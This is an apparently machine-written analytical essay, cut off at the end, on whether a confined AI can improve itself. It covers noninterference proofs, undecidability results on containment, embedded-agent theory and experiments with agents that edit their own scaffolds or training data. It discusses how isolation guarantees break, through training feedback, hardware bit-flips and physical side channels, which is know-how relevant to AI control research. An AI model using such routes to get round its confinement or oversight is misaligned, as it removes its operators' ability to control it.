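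The new AI's speed is easy to estimate. Suppose the host performs 100 billion operations a second and the woodcutter's network needs 1 billion for each decision, so the network can make 100 decisions a second. Suppose also that the host needs 100 operations to simulate one operation of the wooden computer. Even with the whole host devoted to it, the wooden computer performs only 1 billion operations a second, so an exact copy of the woodcutter's network would make one decision a second on it. To run faster than the original, a new design would have to use fewer than 10 million operations per decision, which makes it more than 100 times as efficient. If that AI then simulates a second computer on the first, with the same slowdown, an AI on the second computer would have to be more than 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as efficient.

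The villagers can avoid the second layer by running each new design directly on the wooden computer in place of the last one. The slowdown then stays at a factor of 100 for every generation. If each design is three times as efficient as the one before, the fourth is 81 times as efficient as the original but still runs slower, while the fifth is 243 times as efficient and runs more than twice as fast. The woodcutter can do the early design work at full speed on its own network. This arithmetic doesn't establish whether five such improvements exist.

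Speed is also only one kind of improvement. A slow planner that makes much better decisions may be worth having if the harvest is months away. The villagers live by village time, so if the host takes a year to compute one village day, they notice nothing, and their computer seems as fast as the game's rules allow. The factor of 100 is a burden on the operators, who can contain it by capping the memory or computing time that the village receives. Such a cap limits this kind of improvement more than locking the woodcutter's weights does.

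### What "cannot modify" means exactly

Step 3 of the argument, that the AI cannot change its code, has a precise counterpart in computer security called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes the idea as follows: one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees. To state this for the woodcutter, take any sequence of events w, and let w′ be the same sequence with all the woodcutter's actions deleted. Noninterference requires that, for every w,

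outside(w) = outside(w′)

where "outside" means the state of everything except a permitted set. Here the permitted set would be the part of the host's memory that stores the village. The weights are not in it, so if the equation holds, the woodcutter cannot modify them.

The equation covers every possible sequence of actions, so it doesn't matter how clever the woodcutter is. This is a much stronger guarantee than hoping an AI won't find a way out, but it is easy to break. If a training process adjusts the weights according to how well the woodcutter plays, as happens with SIMA 2, different play leads to different weights. Noninterference then fails, even though the woodcutter never touches a weight and may not know that it has any. It also fails if a programmer watches the screen and edits the weights in response to what the woodcutter does. The property can still hold for an agent whose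 weights are fixed.

No similar guarantee could keep the woodcutter from learning anything about its weights. Changing the weights would have to make no difference to anything it saw, but the weights determine its actions, and it sees the results. It therefore gets some evidence about its own workings, though never enough to identify the exact weights.

People have proved properties like these for real software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs on the same computer separate. Its developers proved that the machine code for some processors does what its specification describes and nothing more. They also proved "integrity", meaning that data cannot be changed without permission. They warn that a formal proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may not be what they meant or wanted. If the studio's specification listed the weights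 as something the game may write to, even a flawless proof would not protect them.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor that the developers assume are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as specified and that nobody has tampered with it. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, seL4's guarantees no longer apply. Some memory chips have had a flaw that let a program flip bits it had no permission to change by repeatedly reading nearby ones. The standard model of noninterference also assumes that people can get information from a system only through its outputs, as lecture slides from Purdue University note, but real computers also give off heat and take measurable amounts of time. A proof of noninterference can therefore rule out escape through the modeled software,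 but not through physical effects missing from the model.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, is the result people usually cite as a reason to think a program could never properly understand programs, including itself. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

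The recursion theorem gives a quick proof that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program ever outputs the word "fire". For any proposed checker, the theorem gives a program that gets its own text and runs the checker on it. If the answer is "never", the program outputs "fire". If the answer is "sometimes", it outputs "log" and stops. Either way, the checker is wrong about this program.

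Checkers can still do a great deal. A simple checker can confirm that a program whose only instruction is to output "log" never outputs "fire". A checker can also avoid ever being wrong if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to what a program does in its first million steps, which anyone can find out by running it.

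Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights that looks at one picture at a time, because the number of possible pictures is finite and somebody could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many to try, since even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2^100 versions, and testing a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Understanding such a network therefore requires a better method, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out.

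The theorem matters more to an AI that wants a guarantee about a successor. Lu shows that the difficulty arises even in comparing two programs that always give a yes-or-no answer. A search through the inputs will eventually find a disagreement if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever, and no general method can tell in advance which will happen. But an AI that designs its own successor can choose designs it knows how to analyze, and Lu proves that for some known families of programs a limited number of questions is enough.

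An AI can also improve without a guarantee. In one of Lu's experiments, a learner tried to find a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions, nearly all of them from a narrow range. Using a statistical test that aimed for an error rate of at most 2%, the learner was able to stop asking in about 91% of 600 trials, with an average error of about 0.3%. It could stop in only about 5% of trials if it had to wait for proof that the rule was right for every possible input. These tasks were small and artificial, but they show that becoming reliable can be much easier than proving that one is always right.

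### Whether containment is undecidable

Researchers have also used computability theory to argue against confinement. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues define an AI as containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. They then prove that no program can always tell whether an AI would harm people.

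Their proof starts from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so there can't be one.

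The proof is correct, but the title claims much more than the proof supports. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves explain that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable. An operator only has to judge the program about to run, not every possible program, and can refuse to run anything that isn't provably safe. This policy would stop every harmful program, but it doesn't count as containment under their definition because it would also block many harmless ones. They also state Rice's theorem too broadly, as a result about any property that some programs have and others lack. Having more than ten internal states is such a property, and it can be checked by counting.

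The proof even depends on a form of confinement, because it requires that running T be harmless in itself, on the grounds that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". A program that cannot affect anything outside itself is safe whatever it computes, so the theorem is not an argument against sealing an AI off completely. It applies to an AI that acts on the world while a checker tries to predict the consequences.

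Alfonseca and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that a superintelligence will be useful against epidemics or poverty only if it can run any program and take in the state of the world, and that existing verification methods can't handle such systems. That may be true in practice, but it depends on what today's methods can handle and what people will want from AI, and doesn't follow from the halting problem. Some programs written in a general-purpose programming language can still be analyzed, as seL4 has been.

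### Worlds that simulate themselves

Wolpert applies both the recursion theorem and Rice's theorem to simulated universes. Using the recursion theorem, he proves that if a world's future is computable and the world contains a general-purpose computer with expandable memory, that computer can simulate the whole world, including itself. For any future moment, there is a program that takes the state of the computer's surroundings as input and outputs the state of the whole world at that moment.

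This partly answers the objection that a system trying to predict itself would never finish. The simulation can finish, but Wolpert proves that it always finishes after the moment it is predicting. If the computer had the answer by that moment, its memory would then have to contain descriptions of both its own entire contents and the surroundings. Together, these descriptions would be too long to fit in that memory.

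One simple way to do this is for the computer to record the starting state of its surroundings and then only count until the chosen moment. Afterwards, it works out what happened outside in the meantime. Its own state at that moment is easy to describe because it was only counting. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating and shows how to build a version that keeps calculating throughout. An embedded AI could in principle use this method to reconstruct its own past completely, but not to predict what it would do next.

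The result is less useful to a separately run AI. The woodcutter's mind depends on weights that are not in the village, so a village computer could reproduce its behavior only if somebody supplied the missing information. Mathematics shows that a program that reproduces this behavior exists, but not that anyone in the village could find it.

Wolpert concludes from Rice's theorem that no general method can decide which worlds can simulate which others, or which can simulate themselves. He adds that people could never be sure they don't live in a world that simulates itself accurately only up to some future date. This seems to go too far, for the same reason as the claim about containment. Even if no test works for every world, someone might still be able to settle the question for a particular one. Wolpert's results here also assume that the computer and its surroundings each have infinitely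 many possible states. A village on a host with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search could in principle answer such questions about it.

### Agents outside and inside their worlds

AIXI, the idealized agent that considers every computable environment, is outside its world by definition. Leaving out the way it adapts its plans to new observations, it chooses the actions that maximize

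Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward from q)

where the sum runs over every program q that could be producing its observations, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The actions are inputs to q. Nothing that happens inside q can alter the rule that chooses them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are therefore true of AIXI because of how Hutter defined it, and AIXI is no evidence that they are true of other agents.

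*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into its world in two stages. In the first, the world stores the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still does the agent's thinking. At each step the agent proposes a new version of its code, and the world determines the actual next version, which may be the proposed code, an altered form of it or something else.

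This small change lets the agent predict things that AIXI can't, such as that people will give it more efficient code next week. Orseau and Ring point out that the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite would be an improvement, can't predict this either. So even an agent designed to modify itself can fail to represent its code as part of the world. But because the world can now read the agent's code, for any agent there is a world that never rewards it and always rewards every other agent, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every world.

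In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent's computations, so the agent has only as much computing power as the environment provides. It can try to improve the device it runs on as well as its program. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The programmers choose the starting pattern in a square of cells, part of which is the agent's "heart", and the agent scores a point for each step that the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart, so the agent has to avoid them. After the start, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and everything else.

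Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that this model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to build something, since the model defines the best starting program without giving a practical way to find it. But the model gives a formal basis to the idea of an embedded AI that changes its own workings.

An embedded agent's boundary determines how much it differs from a separate agent. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied agents inside worlds that, like the Game of Life, can run any program. They proved that if everything that affects an agent's interior arrives through its inputs, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that exchanges observations and actions with a partly hidden world. Such an embedded agent is then in much the same position as the woodcutter, until something bypasses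 its inputs and affects its interior directly. Lewandowski and colleagues also note that these worlds always have more capacity than any agent in them. This leaves an embedded agent room to grow, but only because they assume a world without limits, which no real host can provide.

Knowing its own code can also lead an agent to make worse decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and has the source code of itself and its world. It takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money. Consider the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The second half would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if the agent's logic can show this, as it can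 here, the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. An agent like AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its choice as an input from outside.

Researchers have tried to build an AIXI that understands that it is part of its world. The most direct version, joint AIXI, predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that its predictions fail for some sequences of actions, even in a world that just repeats each action back to it. A standard correction to the probabilities fixes this in worlds without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose those sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that joint AIXI's own behavior is probably still too complex to be among the possibilities it considers.

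Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI more favorably. It uses a mathematical device that lets an agent consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, which gives an agent little reason to want faster code. Wyeth and Hutter say that how it would treat repeated self-improvement is an open research question.

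## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves inside a sandbox

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with room in its memory for 60,000 instructions. Every program in it was made of the same cells as its world, like the agent Orseau and Ring described two decades later. Ray explained in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that he started Tierra with one handwritten program of 80 instructions, which could only copy itself.

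To copy itself, the program first had to locate itself in memory. It searched backward for a pattern that marked its beginning, found its end in a similar way, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then reserved a block of that length, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and set the copy running. Programs could read and run one another's instructions, but they could write only in their own block and the one they had reserved. Ray made the simulated computer slightly unreliable, so that it flipped a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions and made further mistakes during copying. When memory filled up, the simulated computer deleted programs, mostly the oldest and most error-prone.

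One of these mistakes produced a parasite. It turned the marker for the copying routine into a second end marker, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80. The program copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying routine, but they could still reproduce by running a neighbor's. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Later, some programs became resistant to them, and others took over the parasites' processing time to make more copies of themselves.

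In Tierra, step 2 of the argument, that an AI's code is not a simulated thing, is false, and so is step 3, that the AI cannot change its code. A program's instructions were in the same memory as everything else in its world. Part of step 4 is also false, since every program with a working copying routine inspected itself. But the faulty measurement shows that no program understood what it found, and the changes to the code came from random errors. Step 1 held throughout. Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, because on the real one his programs were only data, no more dangerous than a text file.

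### Random programs that began to copy themselves

Ray wrote Tierra's first program himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without a hand-written program to start from. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. The simulator repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program, cut it in half and returned the halves to the soup. A running program could write only to the two strings that formed it. The programming language used only 10 of the 256 possible byte values as instructions, and the simulator did not reward strings for anything they did.

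In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that these copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. Few takeovers seem to have come from copiers already present in the initial random strings, since only 3 of the 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs when the team planted a handwritten copier. Takeovers also didn't depend on random mutation. When the team switched it off and fixed the order in which strings met, about half of the runs still ended in a takeover.

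*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the first, weakens this conclusion. The 2024 team could detect copiers only once they had spread through the soup, but the 2026 team could test each string directly. The soup went through about 5 million strings on average before the first copier appeared. Drawing strings completely at random took 29 million, but drawing strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. So self-modification was not an especially good way to find a copier, though programs did have to interact for one to spread. The comparison slightly favors the instruction-rich strings, because the researchers used their knowledge of which bytes were instructions to choose the mixture.

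Whether self-copying programs appear also depends heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions, although handwritten copiers spread quickly when the 2024 team planted them. Putting code inside the world therefore lets programs change themselves but doesn't necessarily make it likely that they will. The programs had no task besides surviving, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could make itself more capable.

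Game-playing agents such as SIMA 2 cannot find their own weights by exploring a game like Valheim, because the weights are stored outside the game. A program in Tierra, by contrast, needed only a single search to find its own first instruction.

### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

A language-model agent falls between these cases if its developers let it edit its scaffold, but not its weights, in a sandbox. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is named after the Gödel machine, which must prove that a change is beneficial before making it. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and then tests it.

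The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with a deliberately basic scaffold. It had one tool for running commands and another that could display or replace a file only as a whole. The system keeps an archive of working agents, which at the start held only this one. Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is random, but an agent's chance is proportional to

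1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

where s is the share of test tasks it solves and c is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. That is about twice the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks. Weak agents therefore always have some chance of becoming parents.

Next, another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then writes a bug report describing one general improvement. The parent receives this report as a normal programming job, but the program it has to fix is a copy of its own scaffold. The edited copy is the child. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well enough. It adds the child to the archive if the child runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent. About half of the children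 passed, and the rest had broken something essential.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
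| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, latest agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

In the third row, which is the most informative about self-improvement, the starting agent made every edit and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Only about 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain therefore depended on better agents doing the editing. Keeping an archive made a bigger difference. Without one, a single bad edit handicapped every later agent, and the score barely changed.

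The changes were fairly mundane. Later agents could view part of a file and replace a particular passage. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one. Claude's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work.

For these agents, steps 2 and 3 are false of the scaffold and true of the weights. If an agent's code includes its scaffold, step 6, that a confined AI cannot become more capable, is also false. No agent in the archive ever altered itself. Each one edited a copy, so the children were strictly successors that shared its weights. A defender of the argument could therefore correctly say that step 3 holds as literally worded, but the agents still had everything they needed to make better versions of themselves, and they did so inside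 a sandbox without affecting the host.

A more serious reply is that a scaffold is only equipment, and improving it doesn't make the model itself more capable. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same editing procedure with three models and eight programming languages. They similarly concluded that a scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, closes the gap between what a model can do and what it does. On this view, the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly drew out ability that Claude's weights already contained. Even if that is right, the final agent could do work that the first one could not.

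### When the editor makes things worse

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a second model to decide what needed fixing. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used a single model. It attempted 60 tasks, read the records of its successes and failures, and edited the scaffold that was running it. The next round used the edited scaffold. Xu began with a 49-line scaffold, repeated the cycle five times, and let the model change any part of it.

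OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average score on unseen tasks from 55.7% to 60.6% by rewriting its scaffold. It scored about the same, 59.6%, in Codex, a scaffold that engineers had built for it. On five benchmarks that weren't used in the process, the average gain was 12.5 points, but nearly all of it came from one benchmark. The starting scaffold had often failed on that benchmark because a search returned more text than the model could take in. Sol added a few lines to shorten long results, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

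GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from the same family, made its scaffold worse, and its average fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. Luna had added a routine that deleted old parts of a conversation when it grew too long, and the routine sometimes deleted the user's request. The agent would then inspect its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out. Luna attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and gradually cut the history that the scaffold kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's procedure accepted any version that ran, so nothing corrected the mistake. Luna had complete access to its scaffold but did not understand why its runs were failing.

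Improvement also gets harder as an agent gets better. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express this with a simple formula. Suppose an agent solves a share p of its tasks. After an edit, it solves a share r of the tasks it used to fail and fails a share q of the tasks it used to solve. Its score then changes by

(1 − p) × r − p × q

Let q be the fraction of an agent's solved tasks that an edit breaks, and r the fraction of its failed tasks that the edit fixes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent solved 20% of its tasks on SWE-bench, and an agent at that level improves as long as q is less than four times r. An agent that solves 73.2% improves only if q is less than about 0.37 times r. A careless edit that improves a weak agent can therefore make a strong one worse.

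Xia and colleagues saw this happen when they used an earlier method, Meta-Harness, to improve an agent on one set of tasks and then tested it on a different benchmark. Its score fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. With the new scaffold, the agent solved tasks worth 12.7 points that it had previously failed, but failed tasks worth 16.8 points that it had previously solved. Their own method adds advice that appears only in particular situations, and it rejects advice tied to the task that inspired it. It gained 13.0 points and lost 9.7, finishing at 76.4%. That was higher than the 74% OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored with the same starting scaffold, although their agent ran on a smaller model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

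### How far the gains carry over

If a scaffold helped only with the model and tasks used to develop it, its gains would look more like memorized tricks than greater ability. Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best scaffold from their SWE-bench run. It solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% in the starting scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. The scaffold from the Polyglot run helped the Claude models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The system had tested its agents with o3-mini in that run, so it may have fixed weaknesses that the Claude models didn't share.

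Results across tasks were similarly uneven. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one developed on Polyglot itself. But the Polyglot scaffold scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

Later systems have produced more transfers of this kind. *FreeEvolve* (2026) reports an average gain of 5.3 points when its scaffolds ran unchanged on two other Claude models, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports gains on two new benchmarks and across models. The scaffold in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) carried over to three other families of models, but the time limit and number of steps had been tuned for GPT-5.4, so a poor result with another model might reflect those settings and not the scaffold. Yang and colleagues found that general working habits transferred between programming languages and that they could combine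 these into one universal scaffold. The parts that dealt with a particular language's tools did not transfer, and the system had to develop them again for each language.

Another kind of transfer would matter more for repeated self-improvement: an agent might get better at making improvements, then use that skill on a new kind of task. The original Darwin Gödel Machine can do this only for programming, where editing one's scaffold and doing the task require the same skill. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part of an agent that does the task and the part that makes the edits into a single program, and let the agent rewrite both.

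This system was tested on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Its accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0% to 71%, but the starting figure is misleading because the first agent scored zero only by giving its answers in the wrong format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at a median of 0%. A version adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, a difference from 71% that was not statistically significant.

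Another test used a task new to the system, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The team froze the editing part and let it produce 50 new agents. The original editing part had a median score of zero. Editing parts from the earlier runs, which involved only paper reviews and robots, produced agents that scored 63%. These editing parts had developed general methods, such as keeping a record of scores and noting which changes had failed. When the team transferred only the part that does the task, the score was 10%.

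This is good evidence that the system had become better at improving agents, but the advantage shrank with time. When the editing part could keep changing and had 200 rounds, agents from the earlier runs reached 64% and agents that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience gave the system a head start, but perhaps no lasting advantage. The team again kept the model's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed, and wrote that its results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

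### Changing weights without reading them

Most of these systems do not change the model's weights, but *Evo²* (2026) adjusts them along with the scaffold. It solved 48.3% of unseen SWE-bench tasks, compared with 41.0% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine and, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges agents by their whole line of descendants.

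A model can also influence its own weights without any access to them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. In one experiment, the model read a short passage and wrote down facts that followed from it. A standard training program then adjusted the model's weights using both. Afterwards, the model had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

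The model also learns which notes are worth writing. It produces several sets for each passage, and the training program updates a temporary copy of the model with each set. The researchers then train the model to write more notes like those that led to the best answers. Before any training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score to only 33.5%, and adding the model's first notes raised it to 39.7%. After the model was trained to write better notes, its notes raised the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model.

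In another experiment, called SEAL, a small model wrote instructions for its own training. For each of a few visual puzzles, it chose how to vary the examples, how large the changes to its weights should be and how many times to go through the material. After it practised making these choices, 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The researchers had picked puzzles that a good choice of settings could solve, so this figure is weak evidence of how the model would do on puzzles in general. A more basic weakness was that the model tended to forget earlier passages as it studied new ones.

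The woodcutter could do something similar if it kept a diary in the village and the studio trained its network on the diary every night. It would never see its weights, so the part of step 4 about inspecting its code would still be true. But its entries would change those weights, and it could learn to write entries that made it a better woodcutter. As with SIMA 2, step 3 would be true only because a training program makes the changes. Writing in the diary would change the weights only if someone connected it to a training program, so SEAL is not evidence that an AI can reach its weights from a world without such a connection.

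### Making later models cheaper to train

A model can also help its successors without changing itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The loop is much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that the program can be almost anything with a measurable result. *FreeEvolve* notes that people prescribe the procedure AlphaEvolve uses to evaluate programs.

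One of the programs was part of the software that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. An operation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% suggests that this one took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

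These savings are valuable at Google's scale but small compared with what runaway self-improvement would require. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each cycle of the loop takes months. More efficient training also doesn't make the next model more capable unless somebody uses the savings for more training or experiments.

AlphaEvolve needed no access to Gemini's weights. The models proposed code, tests measured its speed, and engineers put the result to use. Steps 2 to 4 could all be true of such a model while its proposals still helped to produce a better one. Step 1 is the remaining barrier, since the improvements have to be taken out of the sandbox to help the next Gemini, and people took them out because they wanted to use them.

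### Whether an AI can invent a better one

Writing a new AI is probably harder for an AI locked out of its code than improving its own design would be, but a chain of ever more capable AIs doesn't require any of them to inherit code from the one before. Yampolskiy (2015) made a similar point in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He asked what the "self" in self-improvement refers to if a system replaces most of its source code in each generation, and suggested that such a system is really trying to create a different one that is better at achieving the same goals. He thought the fundamental open problem was whether any system can deliberately invent something more capable than itself.

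Schlak (2026) wrote in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a report for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, that as of July 2026 no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI could already improve small parts of its own software. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, told the magazine that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He has also co-founded a company that is trying to build it. Another researcher, Zitong Yang, was more doubtful. He thought the main obstacle was that AI is not good enough at judging its own results, so a self-improving system might stall after its first attempt.

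An AI that mistakes a failed idea for a successful one will build on it, as Luna did when it kept cutting its scaffold's memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this by scoring every new agent on a benchmark, regardless of what its parent agent expected. A new training method is harder to check because each test requires training a model.

Yang also told the magazine that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, so companies' reports that AI speeds up their own research don't establish that it could direct that research. Both of his objections would apply even to an unconfined AI with full access to its code, because it would still have to choose a promising change and recognize whether it had worked.

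## Experiments on what language models know about their own workings

An AI that has to choose its own improvements would choose better if it understood how it works. A language model could gain that understanding from reading about similar systems during training, from introspection, or from studying its weights or recordings of its internal activity, if people gave it these and the tools to study them. Step 4 of the argument, that an AI that perceives only simulated things cannot inspect or understand its code, does not account for any of these possibilities.

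Most experiments on introspection concern activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Activations change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same in ordinary use. Even a perfect report of a model's activations would not include any of its weights.

### What training teaches a model about itself

A chatbot that says it is a transformer-based language model is probably right, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that this takes no introspection, because developers train models to say it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives a less obvious example, in which a model might correctly say that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, anyone who saw the feedback could say the same.

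Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern in welfare tests was whether its statements about itself were valid. The model often said that it might answer positively only because of its training. This concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence of introspection, because the model learned from public internet text, where people have discussed this problem for years.

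Training can also give a model a habit without describing the habit to it. Betley and colleagues studied this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by training models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe the behavior, for instance by stating that the code they write is insecure. This account follows the summary in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025).

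A 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues makes it less likely that models merely guess their habits from general knowledge about AI. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes how Plunkett's team trained models to make choices in which each feature of an option counted for a randomly chosen amount. The models reported these amounts accurately, although they could not have learned them from other texts because the amounts were random. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that the models might have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

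A model can state a fact about itself that it neither read nor worked out from its surroundings. If the studio trained the woodcutter to keep away from rivers, the woodcutter might be able to say that it avoids rivers, but it would not know which weights were responsible.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model knows anything about itself that another model could not learn by studying it. They asked a model what it would do in imagined situations, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if someone asked it to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should say "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

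Models were bad at predicting their own behavior at first. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, little better than if it had always given the most common answer. After training on its own behavior, it scored 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not seen. Binder and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the first model's behavior from the same facts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable of the two, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage didn't come from one model being better at prediction in general.

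The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behavior.

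Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would say and then finding the second letter. This would explain why the method failed for long answers. Models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in when a user questioned their answer. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

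If this explanation is right, the experiment is weak evidence of self-understanding. A pocket calculator could be built to compute 17 × 23 and display only whether the result is odd, without any information about its own circuits. Similarly, a model can use its own network to find out what the network does without learning how it does it.

### Why other studies found no self-access

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models without any special training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

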